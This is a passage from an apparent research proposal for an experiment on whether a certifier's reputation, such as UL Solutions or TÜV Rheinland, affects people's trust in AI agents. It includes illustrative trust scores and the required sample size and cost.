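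4. Participants receive a small sum of real money and decide how much of it to let the agent handle in a simulation, where fraud can cost them some of it.
5. They then say whether they had heard of the assessor and what they think the certificate covers, including whether it means that the agent's underlying model is safe in other products.

The researchers would need the real organisations' permission, and would have to tell participants afterwards that the certificates were fictitious.

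Varying the test as well as the name matters because a famous name might make people pay less attention to the evidence. Suppose average trust on a seven-point scale came out like this:

| | 3,000 attacks | Document review |
|---|---|---|
| Invented laboratory | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| UL Solutions | 5.0 | 4.9 |

People would trust UL more in both cases, but its name would add 0.4 points to the strong test and 0.9 to the weak one, a document review. They would notice that a document review is weaker evidence when the invented laboratory did it, but would hardly notice when UL did. Their trust in UL would then be less warranted, even though UL had done nothing dishonest. If UL and the invented laboratory scored the same in both cases, UL's name would have no effect on trust, and an old institution's reputation would be of little use in AI except to buyers who already knew about it.

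The experiment would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two names takes about 392 people per name. Detecting that one name shrinks the gap between the strong and weak tests by the same amount takes about 784 people in each of the eight combinations, or 6,272 in all. At the €3.07 that Tausch's team paid each participant, the larger sample would cost about €19,000, plus the money at stake in the simulation.

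A second round could test whether a scandal would make the public trust a certifier less. Before reading about the agent, some participants would see a short news report that the assessor had once approved a dangerous product in another field, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's implants. If they trusted its AI certificate as much as the other participants did, a certifier would have less to fear from the public after exposure than the theory of reputation as a bond assumes. Large customers and insurers might still stop using it, so the researchers should also recruit some people who buy AI for companies.
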